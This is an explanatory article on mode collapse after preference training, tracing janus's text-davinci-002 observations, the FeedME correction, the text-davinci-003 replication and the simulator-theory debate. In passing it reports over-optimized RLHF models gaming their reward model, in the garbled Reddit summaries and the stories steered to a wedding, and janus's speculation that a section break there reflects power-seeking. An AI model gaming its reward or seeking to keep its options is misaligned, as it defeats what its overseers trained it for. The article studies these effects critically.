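# Mode collapse in language models after preference training: the 2022 simulator-theory observation and later measurements

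## Base models, preference training and the simulator view

A language model shows mode collapse when it concentrates probability on a few outputs even though many would be acceptable. An early account is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), written by the pseudonymous researcher janus while at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post examined text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. When asked the same odd question repeatedly, the tuned model gave nearly the same answer each time, while the untuned GPT-3 model gave many different ones. Interpreting that difference requires knowing what the untuned model learned to do and what the tuning changed.

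### Prediction, sampling and temperature

The untuned model, called a base model, is trained only to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore lead to very different continuations, because each token drawn affects the probabilities of later ones.

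The probabilities start out as scores. For each token $i$ the network computes a number $z_i$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a setting that the user picks when sampling. At $T=1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and close to zero the program almost always picks the top one. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. The tokens' ranking stays the same at any positive temperature.

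Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Four possible next tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits. If all four were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, and if one were certain, it would be zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.73 and reduces the entropy from 1.75 to about 1.19 bits.

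During training the model pays a charge, the log loss, of $-\log_2 q$ for each token, where $q$ is the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. Suppose that the four probabilities above are the true frequencies with which those tokens follow some context. A model that reproduces them pays 1.75 bits on average, which is exactly the entropy. A model that predicts the sharpened version pays about 1.96 bits, because the rarer tokens still turn up and now cost more. Spreading the probability evenly costs 2 bits. In general, with true distribution $p$ and prediction $q$,

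$$\text{average log loss} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $q$ matches $p$. Reporting the true probabilities therefore gives the best expected score, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

An ideal base model spreads its probability as widely as the evidence warrants. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes this as having the highest entropy that still fits the data. The model is nearly certain when the context settles the next word, but if ten continuations are plausible, it gives each a probability in proportion to its frequency in the training text. Those frequencies include the text's errors and fashions, and actual models only approximate this ideal.

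### From predictor to assistant

Those frequencies are often a bad guide to what a user wants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the topic. So post-training, the stages after base training that turn a predictor into an assistant, is meant to narrow the model's outputs to some extent.

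The simplest stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example answers. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports fine-tuning the InstructGPT models on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labelers, going through them 16 times. Measured by log loss on held-out examples, the models overfitted after the first pass. The researchers continued because further passes raised both human ratings and the scores of a model trained to predict those ratings.

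Developers can also have people grade a model's answers, then fine-tune the model on the highest-rated ones. The loss is still log loss, a proper scoring rule, but it now rewards matching a filtered collection. If the graders favor one kind of answer, a model that fits the collection perfectly will favor it too.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a second network. In the OpenAI work, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons, so that the gap in reward between two responses gave the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. (Pairs of labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so this was a noisy target.) Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to write responses that score well. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the quantity to maximize on average was

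$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the fine-tuned model it started from. Averaged over the model's own responses, the log ratio is a KL divergence again, now measuring how far the model has drifted from its start. This is the KL penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ means weaker restraint. (The final InstructGPT models also had a term for continued prediction of ordinary text, which OpenAI added to repair losses on standard language tests.)

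OpenAI said it added the penalty to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues say it also keeps outputs diverse and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". How well it can do that depends on $\beta$, the shape of the reward and the starting model. The penalty ties the model to the SFT model rather than the base model, so it cannot bring back variety that supervised fine-tuning has already removed.

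Log loss measures, over many examples, how closely the model's whole distribution matches the distribution of the data. A reward model instead grades one response at a time, so a thousand copies of a good response earn as much reward as a thousand different responses with the same grade.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same penalized objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight; when Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens DPO to supervised learning, and the two are close in practice because DPO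 doesn't require sampling from the model during training. Preference training consists of fine-tuning on highly rated samples, RLHF and DPO, which all rely on judgments of which outputs are better.

### The simulator view

On 2 September 2022, two months before the post on mode collapse, janus published *Simulators*, an essay about what kind of system a base model is. Earlier writers on AI risk had sorted hypothetical systems into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, and tools. *Simulators* argued that GPT-3 could be prompted to resemble any of these, but that none of them described it. Given a question, a base model produces a likely continuation of the text, which may or may not be an answer.

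The essay distinguishes the simulator, which is the model considered as a rule for continuing text, from a simulacrum, which is a character or process that the text contains. janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern every stroke of a student's pen. If the student fails an exam, nobody says that the laws of physics have not learned the material. In the same way, a stupid answer in GPT-3's output is a fact about the simulacrum that one prompt happened to produce. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, retells a case from the essay in which a user got a poor answer, then got a good one by asking the same model how a super-smart AI would answer.

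The simulator view also treats the prompt as partial evidence about which process is producing the text. A page of text leaves open most facts about its origin, such as who wrote it, for whom, and whether it was sincere. The model's predictions therefore average over the processes that remain plausible, and each sampled token adds evidence about which one is at work. For example, a letter that opens with an apology might come from a landlord or a surgeon, but once the model samples the word "rent", a surgeon becomes much less likely.

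The simulator view's most important implication for mode collapse is that one prompt should lead to many continuations, often inconsistent with one another. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes a base model's prompt as a window onto possible worlds. Different samples give the story different futures and also imply different pasts, because they settle facts that the prompt left open.

Much of this restates the section on log loss more vividly, and janus made the link explicit. The strict version of the simulation objective in *Simulators* covers only models trained with a proper scoring rule on single-step predictions. janus left the question of how RLHF would alter such a model for later work.

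The word "simulator" caused a long argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a review that the essay's core thesis was wrong. He took a simulator to be something that predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and he saw no reason to think that GPT works that way inside. One of his examples is a document that prints a hash (a code computed from a text, easy to produce and practically impossible to reverse) and then the original text. The person who made the document started with the text, computed the hash, and then put the hash first. A model that predicts from left to right gets the hash before the text, so imitating that person's steps doesn't help. More generally, Habryka expected the network to do a lot of ordinary problem-solving that corresponds to nothing in the process that produced the text. He had also seen readers draw bad conclusions from the essay,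 for instance that language models could never exceed human performance because they only simulate humans.

Charlie Steiner replied that the simulation is the process of sampling text from the model. In his account, the text so far is the state of the simulated world, the model provides the rule for moving from one state to the next, and each added token is one step of time. Joe Collman, another commenter, read the essay as making almost no claim about internal mechanism, but he would have preferred "GPT currently produces simulations" to "GPT is a simulator", which suggests knowledge of how GPT works internally.

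Habryka then asked what the thin version could predict, given that nearly any system that runs step by step would qualify, including the game-playing program AlphaZero. Steiner replied that AlphaZero, if shown the opening moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, would not go on to play in Carlsen's style. Its training selects for winning moves rather than for matching whoever is writing, as a base model's training does. Rohin Shah suggested predicting what a base model will write by finding the real-world process most likely to have produced the context and asking what that process would produce next. Shah called this rule false if taken literally but a good first approximation, and limited it to base models. Habryka accepted that this reading avoided the mistakes he had complained about.

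The reply seems to be a correct reading of the essay, though Habryka's complaint seems right about some of its readers. The thin version of the simulator view is enough for mode collapse, because collapse is a change in the distribution of outputs, which we can measure without knowing how the network computes it. The thin version also gives a testable prediction that a base model's samples should vary about as much as the texts that could plausibly follow the prompt.

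### Where the term "mode collapse" comes from

The name "mode collapse" comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, while a competing network, the discriminator, tries to tell those images from real ones. The paper that introduced the method, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. The later name refers to the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the data have many peaks and the collapsed generator produces samples from only some of them.

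Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator keeps producing images of the same dog from different angles. The tutorial suggests that collapse is likely to occur because, against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by mapping every input to the single image that the discriminator rates most realistic. In a toy example, the discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator moves to another peak in the data distribution, and the cycle repeats without the generator ever covering the whole distribution. An appendix to *Simulators* mentions the underlying weakness, that the discriminator evaluates individual samples and never the distribution they come from. A reward model has the same limitation.

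The term "mode collapse" partly changed meaning when janus borrowed it from work on GANs. A GAN that collapses has failed to learn a known target, the training images. A language model has no such target after preference training, so the natural comparison is with its base model, whose output was varied. *Mysteries of mode collapse* uses the term for drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns. A reply to it, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, made this measurable as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output. The writer Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* uses the term more broadly for any loss of diversity or creativity after post-training, including similarities in style that a reader notices only across many outputs.

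A model can count as collapsed under one of these usages and not under another. Its entropy falls when it stops giving wrong answers to an arithmetic question, which nobody would count as a loss. A model can also keep its entropy high by varying its wording while telling the same story every time.

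## What was seen in text-davinci-002, and whether it held up

janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on 8 November 2022 under the title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and cut the last three words within eleven days. Most of the post consists of screenshots from a text-generation interface. They typically show a prompt, one completion with its tokens colored by probability, and a list of other completions that the same model produced from the same prompt. janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and kept the hypotheses about causes for a later post.

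### Stock answers and a story that stops early

The first prompt was "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, the tuned model, text-davinci-002, kept answering that there is no one answer to this question. It gave most tokens of the answer a very high probability, often above 99%. It answered "Are AIs real?" with almost the same template. davinci's continuations of the bugs prompt varied widely.

These probabilities multiply over a whole answer. If every token of a 40-token answer has a probability of 99%, the model writes exactly that answer about 67% of the time. At 90% per token, it does so only 1.5% of the time. So a modest rise in the probability of each token can make a model repeat itself far more often.

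janus first guessed that the model had overfitted to a pattern in its fine-tuning data, probably a noncommittal reply meant for controversial questions. A question about bugs might superficially resemble a controversial one. What made this guess look insufficient was a piece of fiction. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and had put it in touch with a lawyer. janus asked text-davinci-002 to continue a "greentext", a story format from the message board 4chan in which a narrator called anon tells events in short lines, with the lawyer as narrator. In sample after sample, anon left when the story had hardly begun. Restarting from a slightly later point gave essentially the same ending, except that the Google employee in the story was now usually "disappointed" or "relieved".

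The fine-tuning data can't have held many greentexts about lawyers for language models, so the model had probably not memorized this ending. janus inferred that mode collapse spreads to kinds of text that the tuning did not cover. Testing that inference requires a comparison with a base model, which might also end the story by sending anon home early, but the post shows only text-davinci-002's versions.

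### Random numbers

Random numbers make a cleaner test because the ideal distribution is known and the whole answer is a single token, so its probability can be read without sampling. A fair draw from the 101 integers from 0 to 100 gives each a probability of just under 1%.

janus's prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and then began the reply with "Ok, the integer is". davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a small bump at 42. text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Ian McKenzie, who worked with janus on a related project, plotted both models' probabilities for every number in the range, and the two rankings looked unrelated. If the tuning had only exaggerated davinci's existing preferences, 42 should have come out on top.

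Small changes to the prompt usually left text-davinci-002's most likely number the same and reordered the less likely ones. An entirely different prompt often changed the most likely number, which was usually 97, 33 or 42 and had a probability of about 10% to 70%. A fair draw has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one number has a probability of 70% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 2.9 bits, which fits the word "collapse". If the most likely number has only 10%, the entropy is still about 6.4 bits, so "collapse" is a strong word for that case.

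Scott Alexander had already described some of these experiments in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. With the prompt he showed, the tuned model nearly always picked 63, and when it didn't, it usually picked 66. Alexander noticed that 63 came up more often than the model's 36% probability for it. At temperature 1 the two should roughly match, so either the temperature was lower or the mismatch was due to chance. He said both models had the same temperature setting, so temperature can't explain the difference between them.

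The prompt doesn't say how the answerer chose the number, and people are bad at being random, so a model that imitates a person might be right to give a skewed answer. janus therefore wrote prompts in which the answerer only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still favored one outcome, now the highest number on the die. This skew is an error, because every face of a fair die is equally likely.

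janus did get a fairly flat spread from text-davinci-002 with one prompt, which had the model continue a session with a Python interpreter. Its numbers were more even than davinci's, though less even than those of code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on both text and source code. Putting the same code inside a chat worked much less well. So the tuned model could still produce an even spread, but it didn't do so in the usual question-and-answer format.

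A skewed distribution of random numbers is weak evidence by itself about the effects of preference training. Hopkins et al. (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, tested language models as samplers in controlled settings and found that they struggle to produce reasonable distributions at all. The relevant evidence in janus's experiment is the difference between the tuned and untuned models on the same prompt.

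### Raising the temperature

Several people suggested to janus that text-davinci-002 was merely behaving as if its temperature had been lowered. If so, raising the temperature should restore the variety. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers hardly changed. At 1.9, a nonsense token soon made them incoherent, but until then they stayed close to the claim that there is no universal answer.

For example, say the template's next word has a probability of 99%, and 100 other tokens share the last 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the template's word still has a probability of about 88%. At 1.9, it falls to about 56%, and the other 44% is spread across the whole tail, including tokens that make no sense. At that rate, a 20-token sentence would contain about nine tokens from the tail. Temperature cannot raise the probability of only the few good alternatives, which is what the user wants.

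janus checked whether those alternatives were still there. For the most part they were: the tokens ranked just below the favorite were usually reasonable words, though their probabilities had shrunk to nearly zero. That suggests another repair, which is to remove any token with an extreme probability and rescale the rest. janus pointed out that this fails whenever the extreme probability is correct, as it is for the second half of a half-written word. A program would need to know which confident predictions were justified, and that takes knowledge of the language.

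The test covers two temperature settings and, as far as the post shows, one kind of question, but it does rule out the simplest version of the temperature explanation for that question. Later researchers tested the explanation with far more data.

### Attractors

janus's other argument against the temperature explanation came from editing the model's text. An attractor, a term from the study of dynamical systems, is a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. For a language model, it is an ending or template to which the generated text returns even after someone has altered what came before.

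janus started with text-davinci-002's answer to a variant of the bugs question at temperature 0. The answer ended by leaving it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus then changed a word or phrase early in the answer and had the model continue from there. The captions in *Mysteries of mode collapse* identify the hand-edited text by its white background.

In the first edit, janus replaced the word "there" with "bugs" in the middle of the opening sentence. The model continued the sentence sensibly and reached nearly the same conclusion in a different word order. In a stranger second edit, janus changed the explanation of why some people think bugs are real to say that "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model again continued sensibly, and its final sentence matched the original word for word. Janus made several more edits before the model reached a different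 conclusion, that bugs probably are real. Even then, the model gave nearly every token of the new answer a high probability.

The text generally departed from the template just long enough to accommodate the edit, then returned to the template. janus reported finding no such attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

The post's most original observation is that the model returns to its favorite answer after the text is edited, which a model with a favorite answer need not do. A low temperature makes each step more predictable given the text so far, but it doesn't by itself make different texts converge. The evidence for this observation is thin. The post shows five edits to one answer, all at temperature 0, and no matching edits for davinci. That comparison matters because a good base model would also tend to end a short essay on a vague question with a vague conclusion.

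Not every prompt led to collapse. janus found it most reliably in question-and-answer formats and instructions, which probably resembled the tuning data. It was also common where the model could copy from the prompt. When asked to continue from a summary, text-davinci-002 tended to repeat it almost verbatim, while davinci didn't. On other prompts, the tuned model's completions differed from one another in meaningful ways, although it was still more confident than davinci usually is.

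Examples in the prompt could also prevent collapse. Riley Goodside had posted GPT-3's descriptions of the shapes of letters, which were mostly wrong and kept recombining rectangles with straight and curved lines. Goodside called the model only GPT-3, but janus guessed from the style that it was text-davinci-002. When janus supplied several sample descriptions, each approaching its letter differently, text-davinci-002 described other letters fairly accurately, an ability that the repeated template had hidden.

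### Two over-optimized models

janus added two older cases from OpenAI, both of models that reinforcement learning had pushed too far. One is in the appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers had used RLHF to train models that summarize posts from the website Reddit. To find out how hard they could push, they trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different coefficient β on the KL penalty. A little optimization improved the summaries in the labelers' eyes. With more, the labelers' preferences fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to them.

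The samples in the appendix come from the far end of that series and all follow one template. A post by a man who wants to take up gymnastics becomes a complaint about someone who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, and a post about an employee who watches Netflix all day becomes one about someone who "stubbornly postponees" a replacement. Both summaries then mention something "negatively effecting" progress or productivity, use the invented word "thoghtwise", and end by begging for a change of policy. The researchers called the summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies. They also noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, so the content had collapsed much less than the wording.

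This model had reached a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model it started from, compared with 14 and 18 for the two models the paper presents as final. The example therefore shows what happens when RLHF continues long after it stops being useful, and it provides little evidence about models that a company would choose to release.

The other case is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. He told janus that he and his colleagues once accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the story ended up at a wedding party. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model ended the story in progress with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Alexander's account in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* also comes from janus, so it is not separate evidence.

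janus drew a contrast with text-davinci-002, where different kinds of prompts led to different attractors. The wedding party was a single attractor for everything, or at least for every prompt in the fiction dataset that the OpenAI team had used. janus suggested that a model might first acquire many separate attractors, which would merge into one as optimization continued.

The section break also caught janus's attention. A break frees the text from everything that came before it and so widens the range of possible continuations. janus thought that this might be an example of instrumentally convergent power-seeking, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to keep their options open, because options help with almost any goal. From this came three predictions:

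1. The model will use a section break more often when the prompt offers no short, plausible route to a wedding, for instance because the prompt is unlike the training data.
2. Further optimization will make the breaks more frequent.
3. Other over-optimized models will behave in similar ways.

As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into it. Anyone with such a model could test the first two predictions by counting section breaks, but a positive result wouldn't establish the power-seeking interpretation. Section breaks are common in fiction, and if the reward favors weddings, training will strengthen whatever leads to one. Under this explanation too, a break is more useful when reaching the wedding would otherwise take a long detour. The anecdote comes without prompts, samples or counts, so it can illustrate a global attractor but can't show how common such attractors are.

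### The correction

On 19 November 2022, janus wrote in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Over several months, janus had attributed the model's odd behavior to RLHF in conversations with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. janus no longer remembered where the assumption had come from, and apologized for helping to spread it.

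It was easy to assume that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced the InstructGPT models, named RLHF as the core technique behind them, and said they were now the default on OpenAI's API. A footnote added that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI promised to describe in a later publication.

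Soon after the correction, OpenAI published an explanation in its online model index for researchers. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the relevant entries. OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI called this method FeedME, which *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) expands as "Feedback Made Easy". FeedME uses no reward model or reinforcement learning.

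The index also described a newer model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from the data company Scale, also reported that OpenAI trained the older model with supervised fine-tuning and the newer one with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model | Training | Role in the dispute |
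|---|---|---|
| davinci | Text prediction only | janus's comparison model |
| code-davinci-002 | Text prediction on language and source code | Starting point of text-davinci-002 |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | The model in which janus saw mode collapse |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF with PPO | The test of whether RLHF causes the same thing |

The correction doesn't change the observations. text-davinci-002 gave 97 a high probability regardless of how OpenAI had trained it, and janus told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post said RLHF. The correction does remove the evidence for the causal claim in the title, because a model that never went through RLHF can't show what RLHF does, unless RLHF shaped it indirectly. janus still thought that RLHF could produce collapse and attractors, but that view now rested on the summarizer and the wedding parties, which both came from over-optimized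 models.

RLHF may have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. One commenter on the update had asked Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, which models had written the samples that labelers rated. Leike answered that they were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models, if any. If some of those models had collapsed after RLHF, training on their samples could have passed the collapse on to text-davinci-002. But Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, and they could have been earlier FeedME models or models fine-tuned only on human writing.

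FeedME is still preference training, so the correction did not affect the broader claim that a model can lose variety after such training. The narrower claim about reinforcement learning had to be tested on a model trained with RLHF.

### The replication with text-davinci-003

In March 2023, another researcher at Conjecture tried janus's tests on such a model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compares text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with a base model on several prompts for random numbers. Two prompts came from janus. One was the question with the reply that starts "Ok, the integer is", and the other was a chat in which a person asks a friendly AI assistant to think of an integer. Two new prompts imitated a Python session and a Unix shell session, each stopping just before the computer would print a random number. Another was a request for a number "uniformly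 at random" between 1 and 100.

text-davinci-003 didn't collapse to 97 on janus's original question. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. The base model had the lowest entropy of the three on the question about a uniformly random number, but the author called this result weaker than hoped because text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number in the range.

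The entropy estimates were rough because OpenAI's API didn't report the probability of every token, so the author had to allow for the possibility that the unreported probability was spread evenly. The most likely tokens account for less of the total when a distribution is flatter, so the estimates are least reliable for the models with the flattest distributions, which are the ones doing best.

The choice of prompts also weakens the negative result. Two of the four looked like computer sessions, and janus had already reported that a Python session makes text-davinci-002's numbers fairly even, so finding no collapse there agrees with *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The replication's author also tried rewriting the computer sessions as questions and answers, and early attempts didn't produce collapse. On the two prompts that came from janus, the replication confirmed that text-davinci-002 does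 collapse, but text-davinci-003 did not behave the same way.

The story about LaMDA's lawyer held up less well. The author gave davinci part of the greentext, ending before any mention of leaving, and sampled ten completions at a temperature of 0.3. Anon left within a few lines in six of them, three got stuck repeating the same few lines, and one did neither. The early exit that had seemed odd in text-davinci-002 was therefore already a likely continuation for a model with no preference training.

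Six out of ten is a loose estimate, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to almost 90%. The low temperature matters more, because at 0.3 a token that is twice as likely as its rival becomes about ten times as likely, so davinci would have looked repetitive on many prompts. The experiment shows that the ending was not unique to the tuned model, but not that davinci would repeat it as often at temperature 1.

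The author also used text-davinci-003 to argue against the indirect route. If an RLHF model's output doesn't collapse, the argument goes, then samples from RLHF models can't have passed collapse on to text-davinci-002, and something else in its training must have caused it. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003 after text-davinci-002, so the newer model can't have been among the previously trained models that Leike mentioned. Its varied output is therefore only weak evidence about theirs.

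### Which base model?

The replication at first used davinci as the base model, as janus had done. A commenter objected that OpenAI had built both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002, so they should be compared with that model instead. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* also describes text-davinci-002 as built from code-davinci-002. The choice matters because any difference between davinci and a tuned model could come from the preference training or from the extra training on code that preceded it.

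The objection barely weakens janus's claim about random numbers. In a footnote to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus had already named code-davinci-002 as the more likely base for text-davinci-002, and reported that its number predictions were typically very similar to davinci's and seemed unrelated to text-davinci-002's. So most of the change in the numbers came from the later tuning rather than from the second round of text prediction, which included a good deal of code. The footnote doesn't cover the bugs question or the stories, where davinci is the only base model in the comparison.

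It did more harm to the replication. The author reran the number prompts with code-davinci-002 and replied that the results didn't change much, except that no prompt now gave the base model by far the lowest entropy, as one had with davinci. The author then revised the post to use code-davinci-002 and included the prompt about a uniformly random number. The ten story completions still come from davinci, which is the wrong base model for judging what the tuning added. Another commenter noted that OpenAI was by then removing access to code-davinci-002, so a proper rerun would soon be difficult.

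### Sameness that token entropy can miss

Gwern replied that the replication hadn't convinced him. He wrote that anyone who asked text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT for more than a few poems would notice how narrow they were. He had recently spent a few hours on waka, a traditional form of Japanese verse. text-davinci-002 varied its topics easily and even switched to other forms, while text-davinci-003 gave him nothing usable, only sentimental greeting-card verse. He suspected that janus had been right about the phenomenon but unlucky in the examples chosen.

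He suggested that the mismatch arose because next-token entropy may be the wrong thing to measure. A grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent may have many equally good moves at every turn, all leading to victory. Similarly, the wedding-party model might have had plenty of freedom at each token, perhaps more than usual given the antics on the way to the wedding, and its token entropy could have looked normal.

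A standard identity makes the point exact. Let $Y$ be the whole text of a story and $E$ the kind of ending it has. Since the text fixes the ending,

$$H(Y) = H(E) + H(Y \mid E)$$

If every story ends in a wedding, the first term on the right is zero, but the second can still be arbitrarily large. A model that picks among four equally likely phrasings at each of 20 points in the story has 40 bits of entropy, even if the plot never changes. The number prompts avoid this problem because the next token is the entire answer, but they can't settle much about poems and stories.

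Gwern suggested measuring entropy over longer stretches of text, or using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together, so a collapsed model's samples should form a tight cluster. The replication's author had tried an OpenAI embedding model but gave up because it placed similar completions far apart.

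The two also disagreed about which model had collapsed. The author asked whether Gwern thought text-davinci-002 collapses on numbers and text-davinci-003 on poems. Gwern said he would rank davinci first for variety, text-davinci-002 second and text-davinci-003 last. In his experience, text-davinci-002 gave mediocre work by default, but a good prompt or a few examples easily moved it off that default, while text-davinci-003 was harder to move. The number prompts suggest the opposite, but both observations could be right, since neither number prompts nor waka represent everything people write.

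His evidence is one experienced user's impression, without counts, and he hadn't used code-davinci-002 enough to have an opinion about it. Such impressions can also change. In the same thread, Gwern wrote that he was much happier with GPT-4's poetry, but later added that this optimism had been misplaced.

### How far a few prompts reach

Some of these claims need only one good example. If text-davinci-002 gives 97 far more probability than any other number after a given prompt, that is a fact about that model and prompt, and drawing more samples would add nothing. The same is true of the die. These results are enough to refute the idea that preference training doesn't change a model's probabilities where the labelers had no reason to care.

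These examples don't show how often collapse happens. janus picked the prompts because the model had done something striking with them, and reported that others gave varied output. Prompts chosen this way will make collapse look more common than it is. A small set of number prompts can make it look less common, as the replication's half-and-half mix of questions and computer sessions shows. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. In *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, the tuned model contradicted the prompts "Transformer language models are bad" and "Transformer language models don't work", but Alexander could get around this by writing that they "suck". If a coin toss decided which model had the higher entropy on each prompt, the base model would still have a 1 in 16 chance of coming out higher on all four, so even that result would have been weak evidence of a general tendency.

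More prompts would have helped with that, but not with the question about causes. text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differ in training method and may also differ in data, about which OpenAI published almost nothing. If one collapses on a prompt and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* noticed this problem in November 2022, before the replication existed, and proposed that instead of studying OpenAI's models, researchers train their own on known data with several methods and compare the results.

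## What the simulator view predicted and what it explained afterwards

Mode collapse supports simulator theory only to the extent that the theory implied it before anyone had seen it. An explanation fitted to the observations afterwards may still be correct, but those observations can't also test it.

### The order of events

*Simulators*, which janus published on 2 September 2022, contains little about tuned models. In it, janus classed InstructGPT as a genie and treated following instructions as one small part of what a base model learns to imitate. In a list of open questions near the end, janus asked how a simulator's behavior would diverge from the simulation objective once developers modified it with RLHF, rejection sampling (generating many outputs and keeping the best) or similar methods, but did not answer the question.

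Seventeen days later, Scott Alexander reported in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* that the tuned model kept picking the same "random" number. He pointed out that nobody had trained it to do that, and guessed that training it to give efficient answers had somehow made it act as if its temperature were lower. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on 8 November, janus wrote that the collapsed model seemed to behave more like a coherent goal-directed agent than a simulator, and admitted not knowing what this meant. janus also wondered whether it still made sense to call the model's outputs probabilities.

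In print, the observation came before any explanation. But by November, janus had been discussing the model's odd behavior with people for months, so some of the observations could be older than the September essay. If they are, behavior that janus had already seen may have prompted the open question about RLHF.

### What followed from the theory in advance

Simulator theory made one clear prediction, that a base model's samples would be varied, and davinci's varied answers to "Are bugs real?" agree with it. This is a weak test of the theory, since the same prediction follows from log loss alone.

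The theory implied much less about tuned models, because the strict simulation objective doesn't cover models trained on a reward. Their output could become narrower, broader, or different in some other way without contradicting the essay.

Two passages come closer to a prediction. janus noted that an agent that maximizes utility, unlike a model trained on log loss, has no reason to act more randomly when it is unsure. A reader who also believed that RLHF turns a simulator into such an agent could have concluded on 2 September that tuned models would be less varied. But that conclusion depends mostly on the belief about RLHF, and someone who held that belief could have reached the same conclusion without reading the essay.

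The other passage is in the appendix on GANs. janus described a GAN that always draws anime characters in poses that hide their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator controls which pictures the discriminator receives, so hiding hands is the easiest way to avoid detection. janus extended the idea to a hypothetical GAN for text, which might steer conversations away from topics that would expose it. janus did not apply the idea to RLHF, but the same could happen to a language model that graders judge one sample at a time.

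The correction about FeedME is a further problem for the theory. janus had found RLHF a satisfying explanation partly because the model's extreme confidence seemed so contrary to log loss, which means the theory made the wrong cause look right. FeedME is a form of fine-tuning, which usually uses log loss. By the essay's strict definition, text-davinci-002 is therefore still a simulator, but of a smaller and more selective body of text, and its output should be as varied as that text.

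That explains the bugs question if the labelers' favorite samples contained many noncommittal answers. It explains the number 97 less well, since 97 can't have been in many of them. Another possible explanation is overfitting, which OpenAI had seen in InstructGPT's supervised models. An overfitted model can be far more confident than the data warrant, even if its loss is a proper scoring rule. One commenter suspected that too much fine-tuning, by any method, was the general cause.

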